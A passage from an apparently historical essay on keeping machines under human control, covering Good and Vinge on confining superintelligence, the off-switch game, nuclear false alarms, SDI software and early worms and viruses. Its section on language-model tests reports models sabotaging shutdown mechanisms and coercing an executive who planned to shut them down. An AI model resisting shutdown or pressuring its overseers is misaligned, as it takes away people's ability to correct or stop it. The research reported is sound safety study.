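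The later steps do require the machine to have a reason to stay on, which Good's passage doesn't give. But any machine that plans well enough has such a reason, whatever its task, because it can't finish the task if someone switches it off. Good's advice to watch the machine's motivation resembles Wiener's demand that people make sure of the purpose beforehand, and is at least as hard to follow. Voters watch politicians with the help of journalists and rival politicians who are about as clever as the people they are watching, but an ultraintelligent machine would be cleverer than any person watching it.

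### The association that Good wanted

Good hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980, and he proposed an association for this purpose. He argued that even if an ultraintelligent machine was unlikely to be built soon, its repercussions would be so enormous, good or bad, that it was not too soon to consider them. No such machine had appeared by the end of 1978, but his argument doesn't depend on his dates.

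Nobody seems to have founded the association by Good's deadline. Chalmers wrote that Good's 1965 article was largely unappreciated when it appeared, although he was an eminent academic, and that most of the later discussion took place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops outside the universities. The main professional society for AI researchers convened a panel on the field's long-term future in 2008–09, nearly thirty years after the deadline.

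Good did not stick to the order he had asked for. In 1982 he wondered whether people had to solve the old problems of philosophy before they could design an adequately ethical machine. He wrote that nobody could rule out producing an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve them. This extends his 1965 proviso, because the operators would depend on the machine to tell them what goals it should have as well as how to control it.

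### Vinge's argument against confinement

People might fail to use the switch, but they could instead confine the machine so that it can do no harm while it runs. The engineer Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that either physical confinement or built-in rules would let people examine a superhuman machine's results and use them safely. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge rejected both methods in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper he wrote for a symposium sponsored by NASA.

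Vinge argued against physical confinement by asking readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with only a limited data connection to masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. He reasoned that over what the prisoner experienced as years, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. At that difference in speed, a master who spends thirty seconds reading a message gives the prisoner almost a year to prepare the next one.

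Vinge's prisoner escapes because his guards do what he suggests, and the machine in Good's 1970 paper keeps its power on in the same way. The comparison has two weaknesses. It assumes that the prisoner wants to leave, and Vinge gave no separate reason why a machine would. It also assumes that the guards follow advice they cannot check. A machine's operators could instead accept only answers they can verify, such as a mathematical proof that a second program checks line by line. They would then be much harder to mislead, but they would get far less use out of the machine.

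Vinge's objection to built-in rules is about that cost. Rules strict enough to be safe, he thought, would produce a machine clearly less able than unrestricted versions, and human competition would then favour the more dangerous models. The same objection applies to a machine whose guards accept only checkable answers. I find no need for superhuman cunning in this second argument: 

rival organisations are enough to make it work, so it is the stronger of the two.

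Vinge thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. This criticism is fair to the 1965 paper, which Vinge was quoting, but less fair to Good's 1970 paper.

### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, computer scientists at Berkeley, circulated *The Off-Switch Game* in 2016 and presented it at a conference in 2017. The paper works out, for a simple case, when a machine would accept being switched off, which neither Good nor Vinge had done.

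In the game, a robot can take an action worth *U* to a human. The robot aims only at what is good for the human, but it has only a probability distribution for *U*. It can act at once, which yields *U*, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also defer by proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or press the switch. A human who knows *U* will allow the action if *U* is positive and press the switch if it is negative. Deferring therefore has an expected value of E[max(*U*, 0)], while the best the robot can do without the human is max(E[*U*], 0).

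The first quantity is never smaller than the second, because max(*U*, 0) is always at least as large as both *U* and 0. It is larger whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly. Such a robot has a reason to leave the switch alone, since it can learn something about what the human wants from the human's decision to press it.

Suppose an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, the average value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the robot defers to a human who knows which case it is, the human allows the action only if it is good, and the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

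If the human makes the wrong choice 20 per cent of the time, deferring still yields 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, so the robot still defers. But if the robot also raises its estimate of the probability that the action is good to 0.95, acting without deferring yields more.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Human's error rate | Act at once | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
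| 0.6 | 0% | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 20% | −2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 20% | 8.5 | 0 | 7.4 |

In the last row the robot acts without waiting, because the human would block good actions more often than bad ones, and the expected loss from blocking good actions exceeds the expected benefit of preventing bad ones. With these payoffs and this human, the robot stops deferring once its probability that the action is good passes about 0.89.

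Good had told people to watch the machine's motivation. The robot in the game has a perfect motivation, but it still ignores the switch when it is confident enough. If its estimate of 0.95 is correct, the human gains on average. If the true probability is 0.6, the robot loses 2 on average, whereas deferring would have gained 3.2. Operators need the switch for exactly this kind of error. Ryan Carey made the objection more general in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), showing that a programmer's error in the robot's model of human values can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

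The game also assumes that the human decides without the robot's influence. Good's machine chooses its operators, and Vinge's prisoner advises its operators, so both influence whether the operators press the switch. A robot with such influence would learn much less from the human's choice, and the proof would no longer apply.

### Tests on language models

Developers do not write a table of payoffs into a language model, so researchers have to observe what it does when it faces a shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, did this in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave each model a series of simple mathematics problems and access to a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. The researchers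 then recorded whether the model allowed the shutdown or interfered with the mechanism.

In Palisade's early tests, OpenAI's model o3 interfered with shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when the instructions did not mention allowing it, and in 7 of 100 when Palisade asked the model to allow it. The later study covered thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. Rates differed greatly between models and between wordings, and some models interfered in up to 97 per cent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Oddly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the part of the input that developers use for standing instructions.

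Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected to reading the early results as self-preservation. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they pointed out that the models had received conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told the models they tested explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the interference disappeared. This is strong evidence that those models interfered in order to finish the task, not to keep running for its own sake. Conflicting instructions do not explain all of Palisade's later results, since some models interfered even after an explicit prohibition. But a model that developers have rewarded mainly for solving problems might do that without any concern for its own survival.

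Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) comes closer to Good's scenario, because it tested whether a model would pressure the person in charge of the switch. The researchers placed models in an invented company where an executive was planning to shut the model down. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to coerce him in 96 per cent of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models would attempt coercion in an ordinary office.

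Anthropic's data offer some evidence against the objection that the models were only playing a part in an obvious fiction. Claude Opus 4 attempted coercion in about 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those in which it stated that it was in a test. However, a model's statements about its situation are not a reliable guide to what produces its behaviour, and the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

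The cause matters mainly because it determines the remedy. If the instructions conflict, the operator can write clearer ones. But if training has made a model persist with its task regardless, clearer instructions may not be enough, and the operator needs a way to stop the model that it cannot affect. Researchers at Xerox had this for their far simpler worms, which they could stop by sending a special packet.

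## Nuclear warning and missile-defence computers, 1979–1987

No command could stop a ballistic missile after launch, so control depended on officers deciding, in the few minutes before a launch, whether to believe computer warnings of an attack. Warning computers raised serious false alarms in the United States in November 1979 and June 1980, and in the Soviet Union in September 1983.

The American system used satellites to detect the heat of a missile's engine and radars to track the missile. Because they relied on different physical effects, each could check the other. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), under a mountain in Colorado, analysed the data and sent its results to the Pentagon, a reserve centre in Maryland and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles.

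Ambiguous signals were common. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 78 conferences in 1979 in which duty officers assessed a possible threat to North America, in addition to 1,544 routine conferences. If the duty officers could not rule out a threat, more senior officers joined a "threat assessment conference". The last stage, which would have brought in the president, had never taken place.

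### A simulated attack, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, US warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records. Missile crews went on their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, satellite data had still not confirmed any missiles after six minutes, and officers decided not to retaliate.

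The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, attributed the alarm to data from a test scenario that had entered the live warning computers by mistake (*NORAD's Missile Warning System*, 1981). Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. But NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote to the head of the Air Force that four months of work had failed to reproduce the fault, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

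Because the data simulated a Soviet attack, officers could not expect to recognise it as false from its pattern. They had to check whether the satellites and radars had detected anything. NORAD then spent $16 million on a separate test centre so that nobody would need to run tests on the live system again.

### Random twos, June 1980

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the early summer of 1980 a 46-cent chip in the machine that prepared the messages apparently failed and began replacing zeros with twos at random, so that 000 might become 002 or 200. The messages carried no error check, such as an extra digit that would have let the receiving computer detect the corruption. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed no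 missiles, and its staff could not see what they were sending to the other command posts.

On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the reserve centre's display showed 9,000, but nobody raised an alert. The failure on 3 June lasted much longer. The times below come from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), which is a memorandum from Defence Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, and from *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), which reconstructs the events from declassified records.

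| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later 200 |
| 2 | SAC sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes the first conference. Soon afterwards a screen shows 220 missiles that have supposedly already landed |
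| 24 | He upgrades it to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later |

Officers told Hart and Goldwater's staff that all the command posts had recognised the data as false within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any sequence a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

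Even so, the incident went on for half an hour. According to Hart and Goldwater, the duty officer called the more serious conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference automatically set off protective measures, including the launch of the Pacific Command's aircraft. By the senators' account, the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming.

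Engineers added a program to catch the error, and NORAD kept the equipment in the same configuration, hoping to reproduce it. On 6 June the error recurred, and the new program failed to detect it. SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD declared the warning false within four minutes, but SAC did not end its alert for 17 minutes. The chip may not be the whole explanation. Randomly replacing zeros with twos could not have produced the 9,000 missiles of 28 May or the 6 that the Pentagon's screen showed on 6 June. Brown also told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

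Investigators disagreed about how dangerous the false alarms had been. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people had corrected the machine. The GAO wrote that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". The senators are right that no missile came close to launch, but June 1980 was an easy test of human judgement because the false data were incoherent, the sensors contradicted them, and nobody was expecting a war that night. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) summarises the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that officers might have reacted far more strongly if the alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

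### Five missiles, September 1983

The Soviet alarm came at a worse time. Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of a surprise attack since 1981, and documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that in 1983 some Soviet leaders feared a Western first strike. On 1 September that year, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner.

Early on 26 September 1983, a new satellite system reported to a bunker near Moscow that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was genuine. He reported a false alarm before ground radar could confirm or refute the warning. The usual explanation is that the system misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

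American officers had been able to compare their screens with the sensors, but in Petrov's case the sensors themselves were wrong. He later said he doubted the warning because he distrusted the new system and did not believe anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. If the reflections had looked like 200 launches, he would have had only the first reason.

Petrov's reasons are less certain than those of the American officers, because they come mainly from interviews he gave after the Soviet Union collapsed. He could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for the radars. As late as 1987, the computer scientist Alan Borning could not establish whether Soviet warning systems had ever failed in this way.

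### Why launch on warning removes the last check

Launch on warning is the policy of firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack but before any warheads have landed. The only conclusive test of a warning is whether warheads arrive, so the policy requires leaders to act irreversibly before they can be certain that the attack is real.

In about 1960, according to the National Security Archive (2019), planners on the National Security Council's staff noted that commanders could recall bombers but not ballistic missiles. They doubted that anyone should fire "irrecallable" weapons solely because a warning system had reported an attack. When an error set off an alarm in 1980, SAC started aircraft engines and was able to reverse that step by switching them off.

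The policy was attractive because it protected missiles in fixed silos, which were becoming more vulnerable as Soviet missiles grew more accurate. If the silos were empty when the warheads arrived, a first strike would gain little. Harold Brown argued in 1970 that this possibility made such an attack "relatively risky and unattractive", and as defence secretary he supported including the option in the war plan. William Odom of the White House staff wanted to cancel the option in 1979. He thought the warning systems were not good enough and pointed out that the American missiles would also hit empty silos. The Reagan administration decided not to rely on the policy irrevocably, but to leave Moscow unsure whether the United States would follow it.

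A land-based missile took about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and the Soviet Union. Satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning and radars about 15. A 1975 RAND report estimated that American missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Subtracting those seven minutes left American leaders about 18 to 23 minutes to check a warning and decide whether to launch if they acted on satellite data alone, and about 8 if they waited for radar. Soviet leaders had at most 12 minutes from the launch of an American Pershing II missile in Europe, or at most five if their own missiles also needed seven minutes to get away.

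Checking a warning could take up most of the time available. In March 1980, Soviet forces launched missiles from the Kuril Islands, and the possible path of one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The sensors tracked these real missiles correctly, but officers still needed five minutes to establish that they would land in Kamchatka, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980). The false attack of November 1979 took at least six minutes to dismiss. Officials allowed the president a further three to seven minutes to decide how to respond, according to Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA. Gates also described a call that woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning with a report that 2,200 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning President Carter when he learned that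 other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates dated the call to November 1979, but the 2023 reconstruction connects it with the alarm of 3 June 1980, which began shortly before half past two in the morning in Washington.

Operators could just about complete the four tasks in the inequality *n* + *u* + *d* + *a* < *T* during the flight of a land-based missile, but they could hardly do so during the flight of one launched from a submarine near the coast. In the earlier examples, slow operators failed to prevent harm that a machine was causing. Under launch on warning, a false warning does no damage if the operators do nothing, and the harm comes from their response.

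The physicist Richard Garwin proposed a way to make the launch partly reversible. If sensors detected a massive attack, the United States would fire about 50 missiles unarmed and arm them by coded command during the flight. He calculated that random signals would practically never match the code. Borning accepted the calculation but objected that it covered only one of the ways the plan could fail. Garwin would have acted on satellite data without waiting for radar. His plan would have given the Americans more time, but the Soviet Union would have seen 50 missiles approaching and might have fired back before they landed.

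### The computer scientists respond

In 1981 researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, where the worm experiments had taken place, began an electronic discussion about computers and nuclear war. It grew into Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which argued that people who built computers had a duty to tell the public what computers could not do. Virginia Schaefer, a member of another group, High Technology Professionals for Peace in Boston, compared a serious error in the warning system to the failure of a heart pacemaker "multiplied by millions" (Schaefer, in *'Launch On Warning'*).

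The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, took a more cautious position. In October 1984 its council resolved that computer systems can and do fail, and that nobody should take their reliability for granted, especially where failure would put the public at extreme risk. The council wanted developers to establish what a failure would endanger, how reliable the system had to be, how that reliability had been verified, and whether the people who verified it had an interest in the result. The resolution was not binding and did not oppose any particular weapon, but it led to a permanent forum on the risks of computers.

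The fullest analysis was Borning's *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987), which grew out of his work with CPSR. He argued that there was considerable doubt whether anyone could make a military computer reliable enough, and that it would be irresponsible to adopt a policy, such as launch on warning, that assumed it would not fail. He did not claim to prove that such a computer would fail disastrously.

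His best example dates from 5 October 1960, when NORAD's computers reported a massive missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty after a radar in Greenland detected the rising moon. The people who specified the system's behaviour had not thought of the moon, so the false alarm occurred even though no component had broken. A mathematical proof that the program met its specification would not have helped, because such a proof compares one formal description with another and cannot reveal what both leave out. Smith (1985) had made much the same argument about the limits of program correctness at a symposium on unintentional nuclear war.

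Adding spare equipment does not remove the difficulty, because it can make a system complex enough to fail in new ways, as happened with the first space shuttle. The shuttle had four main computers running the same software, and a fifth running a different program in case they failed. A correction to an earlier timing fault created a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would not synchronise when the crew switched them on, and the resulting failure delayed the launch.

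Many such errors eventually show up in use. NORAD soon discovered the moonrise error because the moon rises every day. But nobody could test how the American and Soviet warning systems would behave together in a severe crisis without causing one. This particularly worried Borning because each side reacted to the other's precautions. When about 100 American bomber crews started their engines on 3 June 1980, Soviet forces might have seen them and raised their own readiness. He also described the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis, when American commanders received four reports that together suggested a Soviet offensive, including one of unidentified jets over Turkey that were actually a flock of swans.

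The fault of June 1980 is weaker evidence for Borning's general argument. Standard error checks would have caught it, and he acknowledged that NORAD could improve greatly by using modern engineering. The false alarm caused by the moon supports his argument better, because designers have no technique for identifying what they have forgotten.

### Parnas resigns from the missile-defence panel

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists for a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was to use sensors and weapons, many of them in space, to destroy missiles at every stage of flight. Computers would have to detect the attack, tell warheads from decoys, assign targets to weapons and determine whether each shot had worked.

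David Parnas, a specialist in software engineering, joined the programme's panel on computing and resigned on 28 June 1985. He submitted eight short essays with his resignation, which the ACM's journal reprinted that December. He did not oppose military work and had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) begins with how software differs from older kinds of engineering. If a beam holds at ten tonnes and at twenty, an engineer can normally infer that it will hold at fifteen, because small changes in load produce small changes in behaviour. Changing one digit in a program can send the computer down an entirely different path, and there are far too many paths to test.

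His case against SDI then runs as follows.

1. Software that aims weapons has to include assumptions about its targets. The designers would not know the characteristics of Soviet warheads and decoys, and the enemy could change them on the day of battle. The program would therefore probably contain subtle but fatal errors.
2. Engineers find such errors by testing under realistic conditions. Even a minor change to an aircraft's software requires flight tests, and some errors still appear only in combat. Nobody could stage a full nuclear attack as a test.
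3. Programmers normally repair the remaining errors while the system is in use. Parnas recalled that the Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and that soldiers' trucks in Vietnam had debugging notes on the walls. A missile attack would be over before anyone could repair anything.
4. Nobody could therefore ever be confident that the system would work.

The second step resembles Wiener's observation that nobody can collect a record of nuclear wars for a machine to learn from. Parnas sometimes went further and called the software "unattainable", and Bowyer (2002), a teaching case on the dispute, presents him as arguing that it was impossible in principle. His reasons support the more limited conclusion that the program might work the first time, but nobody would have good grounds for expecting it to, and a government could hardly give up its nuclear weapons on that basis.

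### The defenders' replies

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", replied to Parnas and CPSR in *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. This may be true, but verification requires a correct specification, and Parnas's argument begins with the claim that nobody could write one. In a draft letter, McCarthy (1985) also accused the critics of speaking beyond their competence to support a political cause, which is hard to reconcile with Parnas's career.

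Defenders of missile defence could also point to the space programme, where complicated software had worked well under easier conditions. Spacecraft faced no opponent changing those conditions to confuse them, and controllers could often correct a program during a flight.

The panel that Parnas had left, which became known as the Eastport Study Group, gave a better reply in December 1985. It agreed that the contractors had planned poorly by designing the weapons first and assuming that somebody could write software to coordinate them tightly. The group recommended a decentralised system, in which clusters of sensors and weapons would operate largely on their own, and thought the software for it was feasible. Each cluster would need simpler software, which engineers could test more thoroughly, and if one cluster failed the others would keep working.

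Parnas had already considered designs that tolerate partial failure. In his experience, they worked only if engineers could predict the likely failures from past ones, the failures were rare and independent of one another, the system had spare capacity, and it could miss a deadline without lasting harm. A decentralised design can supply spare capacity and helps if the enemy destroys one cluster, but it gives much less protection against errors that all the clusters share.

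Suppose 1,000 warheads have to pass three layers of defence, each of which misses 10 per cent of them. If the misses are independent, on average one warhead gets through. But if all three layers recognise warheads by the same method, and the enemy has disguised 100 warheads to defeat that method, all 100 get through. Testing each layer separately against the expected warheads would not reveal this shared weakness.

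A defence that stops half of an attack could protect enough missile silos to make a first strike unattractive, and the Eastport group had a reasonable answer for that modest aim. Such a defence could not make nuclear weapons obsolete, as Reagan wanted, because the other half of the attack would still destroy the cities. The group did not show how anyone could justify confidence in the defence he had asked for.

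### What changed, and human control in 2026

NORAD corrected the faults that investigators had found. It changed the format of its line-checking messages, added error checks and installed a display that showed what it was sending. SAC's duty officer had previously had to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. After June 1980, in most circumstances, he had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors first. This check cost almost nothing and might have prevented both of SAC's alerts that month. False events still continued, according to GAO's 1985 testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

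The United States never deployed the shield that Reagan described. Its cost and the end of the Cold War had at least as much to do with this as the software did, so the outcome does not show whether Parnas or Eastport was right.

Launch on warning continued despite criticism. Bruce Blair, an analyst and former missile launch officer, proposed that the United States commit to waiting 24 hours before retaliating, which would have left ample time to expose any false alarm, but the government did not adopt the idea. George W. Bush, as a candidate, and Barack Obama both criticised the reliance on rapid launch, but neither changed the posture in office. The Arms Control Association has said that the American and Russian presidents can each fire hundreds of warheads within minutes, even before an attack has been confirmed. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that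 would let a few officers in a bunker order a strike if they had lost contact with their leaders and nuclear weapons were exploding.

In 2026 the promises to keep people in control of nuclear launch rest on declarations and national policy, not on treaties that other countries can enforce. The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to maintaining human control over all actions critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, and not AI, should control that decision. Russia did not join either statement. In December 2024 the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's order.

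The promises also don't specify what information the person in control will see. Computers have processed warning data since the 1960s, and a human decision depends on the quality of that data. The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* recommends replacing software with simpler hardware where possible and keeping AI out of nuclear command systems altogether, because engineers cannot give sufficient assurance of how it will behave. The 2023 reconstruction of the June 1980 alarms questions how much protection a human in the loop provides. In 1980 officers gave weight to random numbers on a screen even though the sensors showed nothing, but they could telephone NORAD. If an AI system had produced an assessment instead, NORAD's staff might not have known how the system had reached it.

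## Self-copying programs in the laboratory, 1979–1984

At Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, John Shoch and Jon Hupp experimented with programs that spread through a network. They called these programs worms and included a command to stop them. They issued a first report, *Notes on the "Worm" programs*, in May 1980 and published a fuller one, *The "Worm" Programs*, in 1982. In 1983 Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, began to study self-copying programs whose authors might not want them stopped. He proved that no program can identify all such programs.

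### How the Xerox worms worked

The Xerox researchers had more than 100 Altos, an early personal computer, on a local network. An Alto could run only one program at a time, so people tended to close their programs before going home, as Cox (2008) explains in *Worms and Distributed Computations*. The idle machines tested their own memory overnight. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Viruses Can Be Healthy for Innovation*, Shoch wanted to use them for his doctoral research on network traffic, which required running the same test program on about 100 machines. He wrote the first worm so that he wouldn't have to load the program by hand.

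A worm consisted of segments, each a copy of the program running on a different machine. To add another, an existing segment queried machines one at a time until one replied that it was idle. It then sent that machine a request to restart over the network and supplied a copy of itself to load. It could not take over a machine that somebody was using, because an Alto restarted over the network only if the program already running on it accepted the request.

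The segments regularly sent one another status reports. If a segment stopped reporting for long enough, the others removed it from their lists, and one of them searched for a replacement. A full exchange among *n* segments took *n*(*n* − 1) messages, which is 6 for three segments and 9,900 for a hundred. Many worms therefore had only three or four segments, and a researcher who needed more machines could run several worms together.

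The worms did useful work. One telephoned people with wake-up calls at the times they requested, and kept the list of calls in every segment so that it survived if a machine failed. Another divided the frames of an animation among many machines. A third loaded a test program onto as many as 120 Altos, which then exchanged messages in pairs to find faulty network connections.

Shoch and Hupp depended on colleagues to lend them machines. They built every worm without the software needed to operate a disk drive, so that it could not overwrite a disk somebody had left in a machine.

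### The night the machines crashed

Early in the experiments, Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight. The next morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. They suspected but never established that one copy of the program had been corrupted in transit between machines and could no longer start properly. A working segment would load the bad copy onto an idle machine, which would crash. Because the new segment never responded, the worm would still be one segment short, and the working segment would move on to the next machine.

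Restarting a crashed Alto, the standard repair, did not help. The machine went back to its memory test, which responded to the worm's inquiries with a signal that the machine was idle. Because the worm ran on idle machines, a surviving segment then loaded the bad copy again.

The researchers could not easily switch off the surviving segments either, because nothing indicated which machines in the large building were running them, and some machines were in locked rooms. Good had worried about a different problem, that nobody who could reach the power switch would want to use it.

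Shoch and Hupp had prepared for such an incident because of what they called an "ill-formed but very real concern". They used a separate control program to send a packet over the network instructing every running worm to stop, regardless of what else it was doing. All worm activity ceased, without anyone having to locate the segments or unlock the rooms that held the machines.

The packet could not restart the 100 or so crashed Altos because they could not receive anything over the network. Somebody had to walk to each one and restart it. In the inequality *n* + *u* + *d* + *a* < *T*, the packet made *a* very short, but *n* had already lasted most of the night. The packet's main benefit was that restarted machines now stayed up. Repair was tedious but simple, since the worm could not have accessed anyone's disk.

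Shoch and Hupp had included the stop packet as a precaution, and it worked because the corruption had not disabled the faulty program's own instructions for obeying it. The packet would not have stopped a segment that had lost those instructions but could still copy itself.

The date of the incident is uncertain. The Los Angeles Times puts it in 1978, while the computer scientist Paul McJones dates the worm programs to around 1979–1980 (McJones 2019, in *Happy birthday Morris worm*).

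### Keeping a worm to its proper size

Shoch and Hupp thought the biggest problem in managing a worm was controlling its growth. If segments were too quick to treat a silent segment as failed, a single lost message could make them add a machine they did not need. If they waited too long, the worm lost segments faster than it replaced them, and some worms died out.

A worm could also grow too large without any corruption. Suppose a worm has two segments, one at each end of a network cable, and someone temporarily disconnects the middle of the cable. Each segment stops receiving messages from the other and starts a replacement on another machine. When someone reconnects the cable, the worm has four segments instead of two. Every segment has followed its rule correctly, but the rule treats a broken connection as a dead machine.

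Shoch and Hupp made the segments exchange more information. They also had a segment shut itself down if it repeatedly failed to receive reports, on the assumption that the segment itself was at fault. They wrote a separate program, the "worm watcher", that monitored the network and could shrink a worm or shut it down if it grew beyond a set limit. Unlike the stop packet, the watcher did not depend on a person noticing the trouble first. After the initial tests, the worms ran without problems until somebody deliberately stopped them, in one case after more than a month.

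This success came under favourable conditions. The same people wrote the worms and the watcher, and the owners of the machines had agreed to take part, unlike the owners of the machines infected by the Internet worm of 1988.

### Cohen's definition of a virus

Cohen presented his work at a US government computer security conference held in Gaithersburg, Maryland, on 24–26 September 1984, according to NIST's record of the *7th DoD/NBS Computer Security Conference*. The journal reprint, *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by altering them to include a copy of itself, which may differ from the original. Cohen did not count the Xerox worm as a virus because it ran as a separate program and did not alter others.

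A virus runs whenever somebody runs a program that contains it, and it then has all of that person's access rights. If Alice's text editor contains a virus and Bob runs the editor, the virus can alter any program that Bob may alter. If Carol then runs a program it has altered, the virus can reach her programs too, even if she has never dealt with Alice. The virus never needs to break a rule about who may change which file, so passwords and file permissions offer little protection.

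Cohen's definition of a virus does not mention harm. He described a virus that would ask the user's permission, compress a program to save disk space and expand it again when the user ran it. Even a compiler, which translates a programmer's text into a working program, is a virus by his definition when someone uses it to produce a new version of itself. Operators therefore cannot treat every program that copies itself into another as an attack.

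### The permitted experiments

Cohen had the idea for the first computer virus on 3 November 1983, for a weekly seminar on computer security, and the cryptographer Len Adleman thought of the name. The virus took eight hours to write on a shared Unix computer. Cohen (1984) reports in *Experiments with Computer Viruses* that he then obtained permission for five runs on the system.

Fred Cohen put a virus into a new program that drew diagrams of the file system, and announced the program on the system's bulletin board. He triggered every infection by hand, left out any harmful action and had the virus record where it went. In all five runs he gained full rights over the system in under an hour. The fastest run took less than five minutes and the average was under thirty. Even people who knew about the test had their programs infected.

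Cohen had expected to succeed, but not so quickly. He found the explanation in August 1984, when he measured how people shared programs on Unix systems. Administrators tended to try new programs as soon as somebody announced them, using accounts with broad access rights. He estimated that on one system, a virus starting in a system account would spread to 160 users on average, in about a minute once they had logged in. A virus starting in an ordinary user's account would spread to 24 users in ten hours.

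Five runs on one computer are enough to show that a virus can take over a normally run system without exploiting any programming error. They do not reliably indicate how fast a virus would spread on other systems, because Cohen found that the amount of sharing varied greatly between systems.

In July 1984 Cohen tested a virus on a Univac computer that followed the Bell–LaPadula model, a set of rules for protecting military secrets. The rules forbid users to read information above their security level or write information below it. After 26 hours of computer time, he demonstrated a virus that moved from a lower level to a higher one. The rules allow this because it doesn't reveal secrets to lower levels, so users with the lowest clearance can start the widest infections.

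The administrators of the Unix system reacted to the first results by banning all further security experiments, including Cohen's plan to add records that could have helped them trace a virus. He negotiated for months to run tests on other systems at the facility, where the security officer refused even to read his proposals. Cohen called this a fear reaction and argued that such bans stop only people who would have done no harm.

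The administrators had some reason to be cautious, since other people relied on the computers and a student had just shown that he could quickly take one over. But their refusal to keep better records is hard to defend, because the records would have helped them far more than an attacker. Others in government were more receptive to the experiments. A since-declassified article by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, cited them as evidence that the threat was very real.

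### Why no detector is perfect

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that nobody can write a perfect virus detector, meaning a program that could examine any other program and always determine correctly whether it was a virus.

1. Suppose that a perfect detector exists.
2. Someone can then write a program, *C*, that runs the detector on *C* itself and does the opposite of the verdict.
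3. If the verdict is "virus", *C* infects nothing. It is therefore not a virus, and the detector is wrong.
4. If the verdict is "not a virus", *C* infects another program. It is therefore a virus, and the detector is wrong again.
5. Both possible verdicts are wrong, so the detector is not perfect after all.

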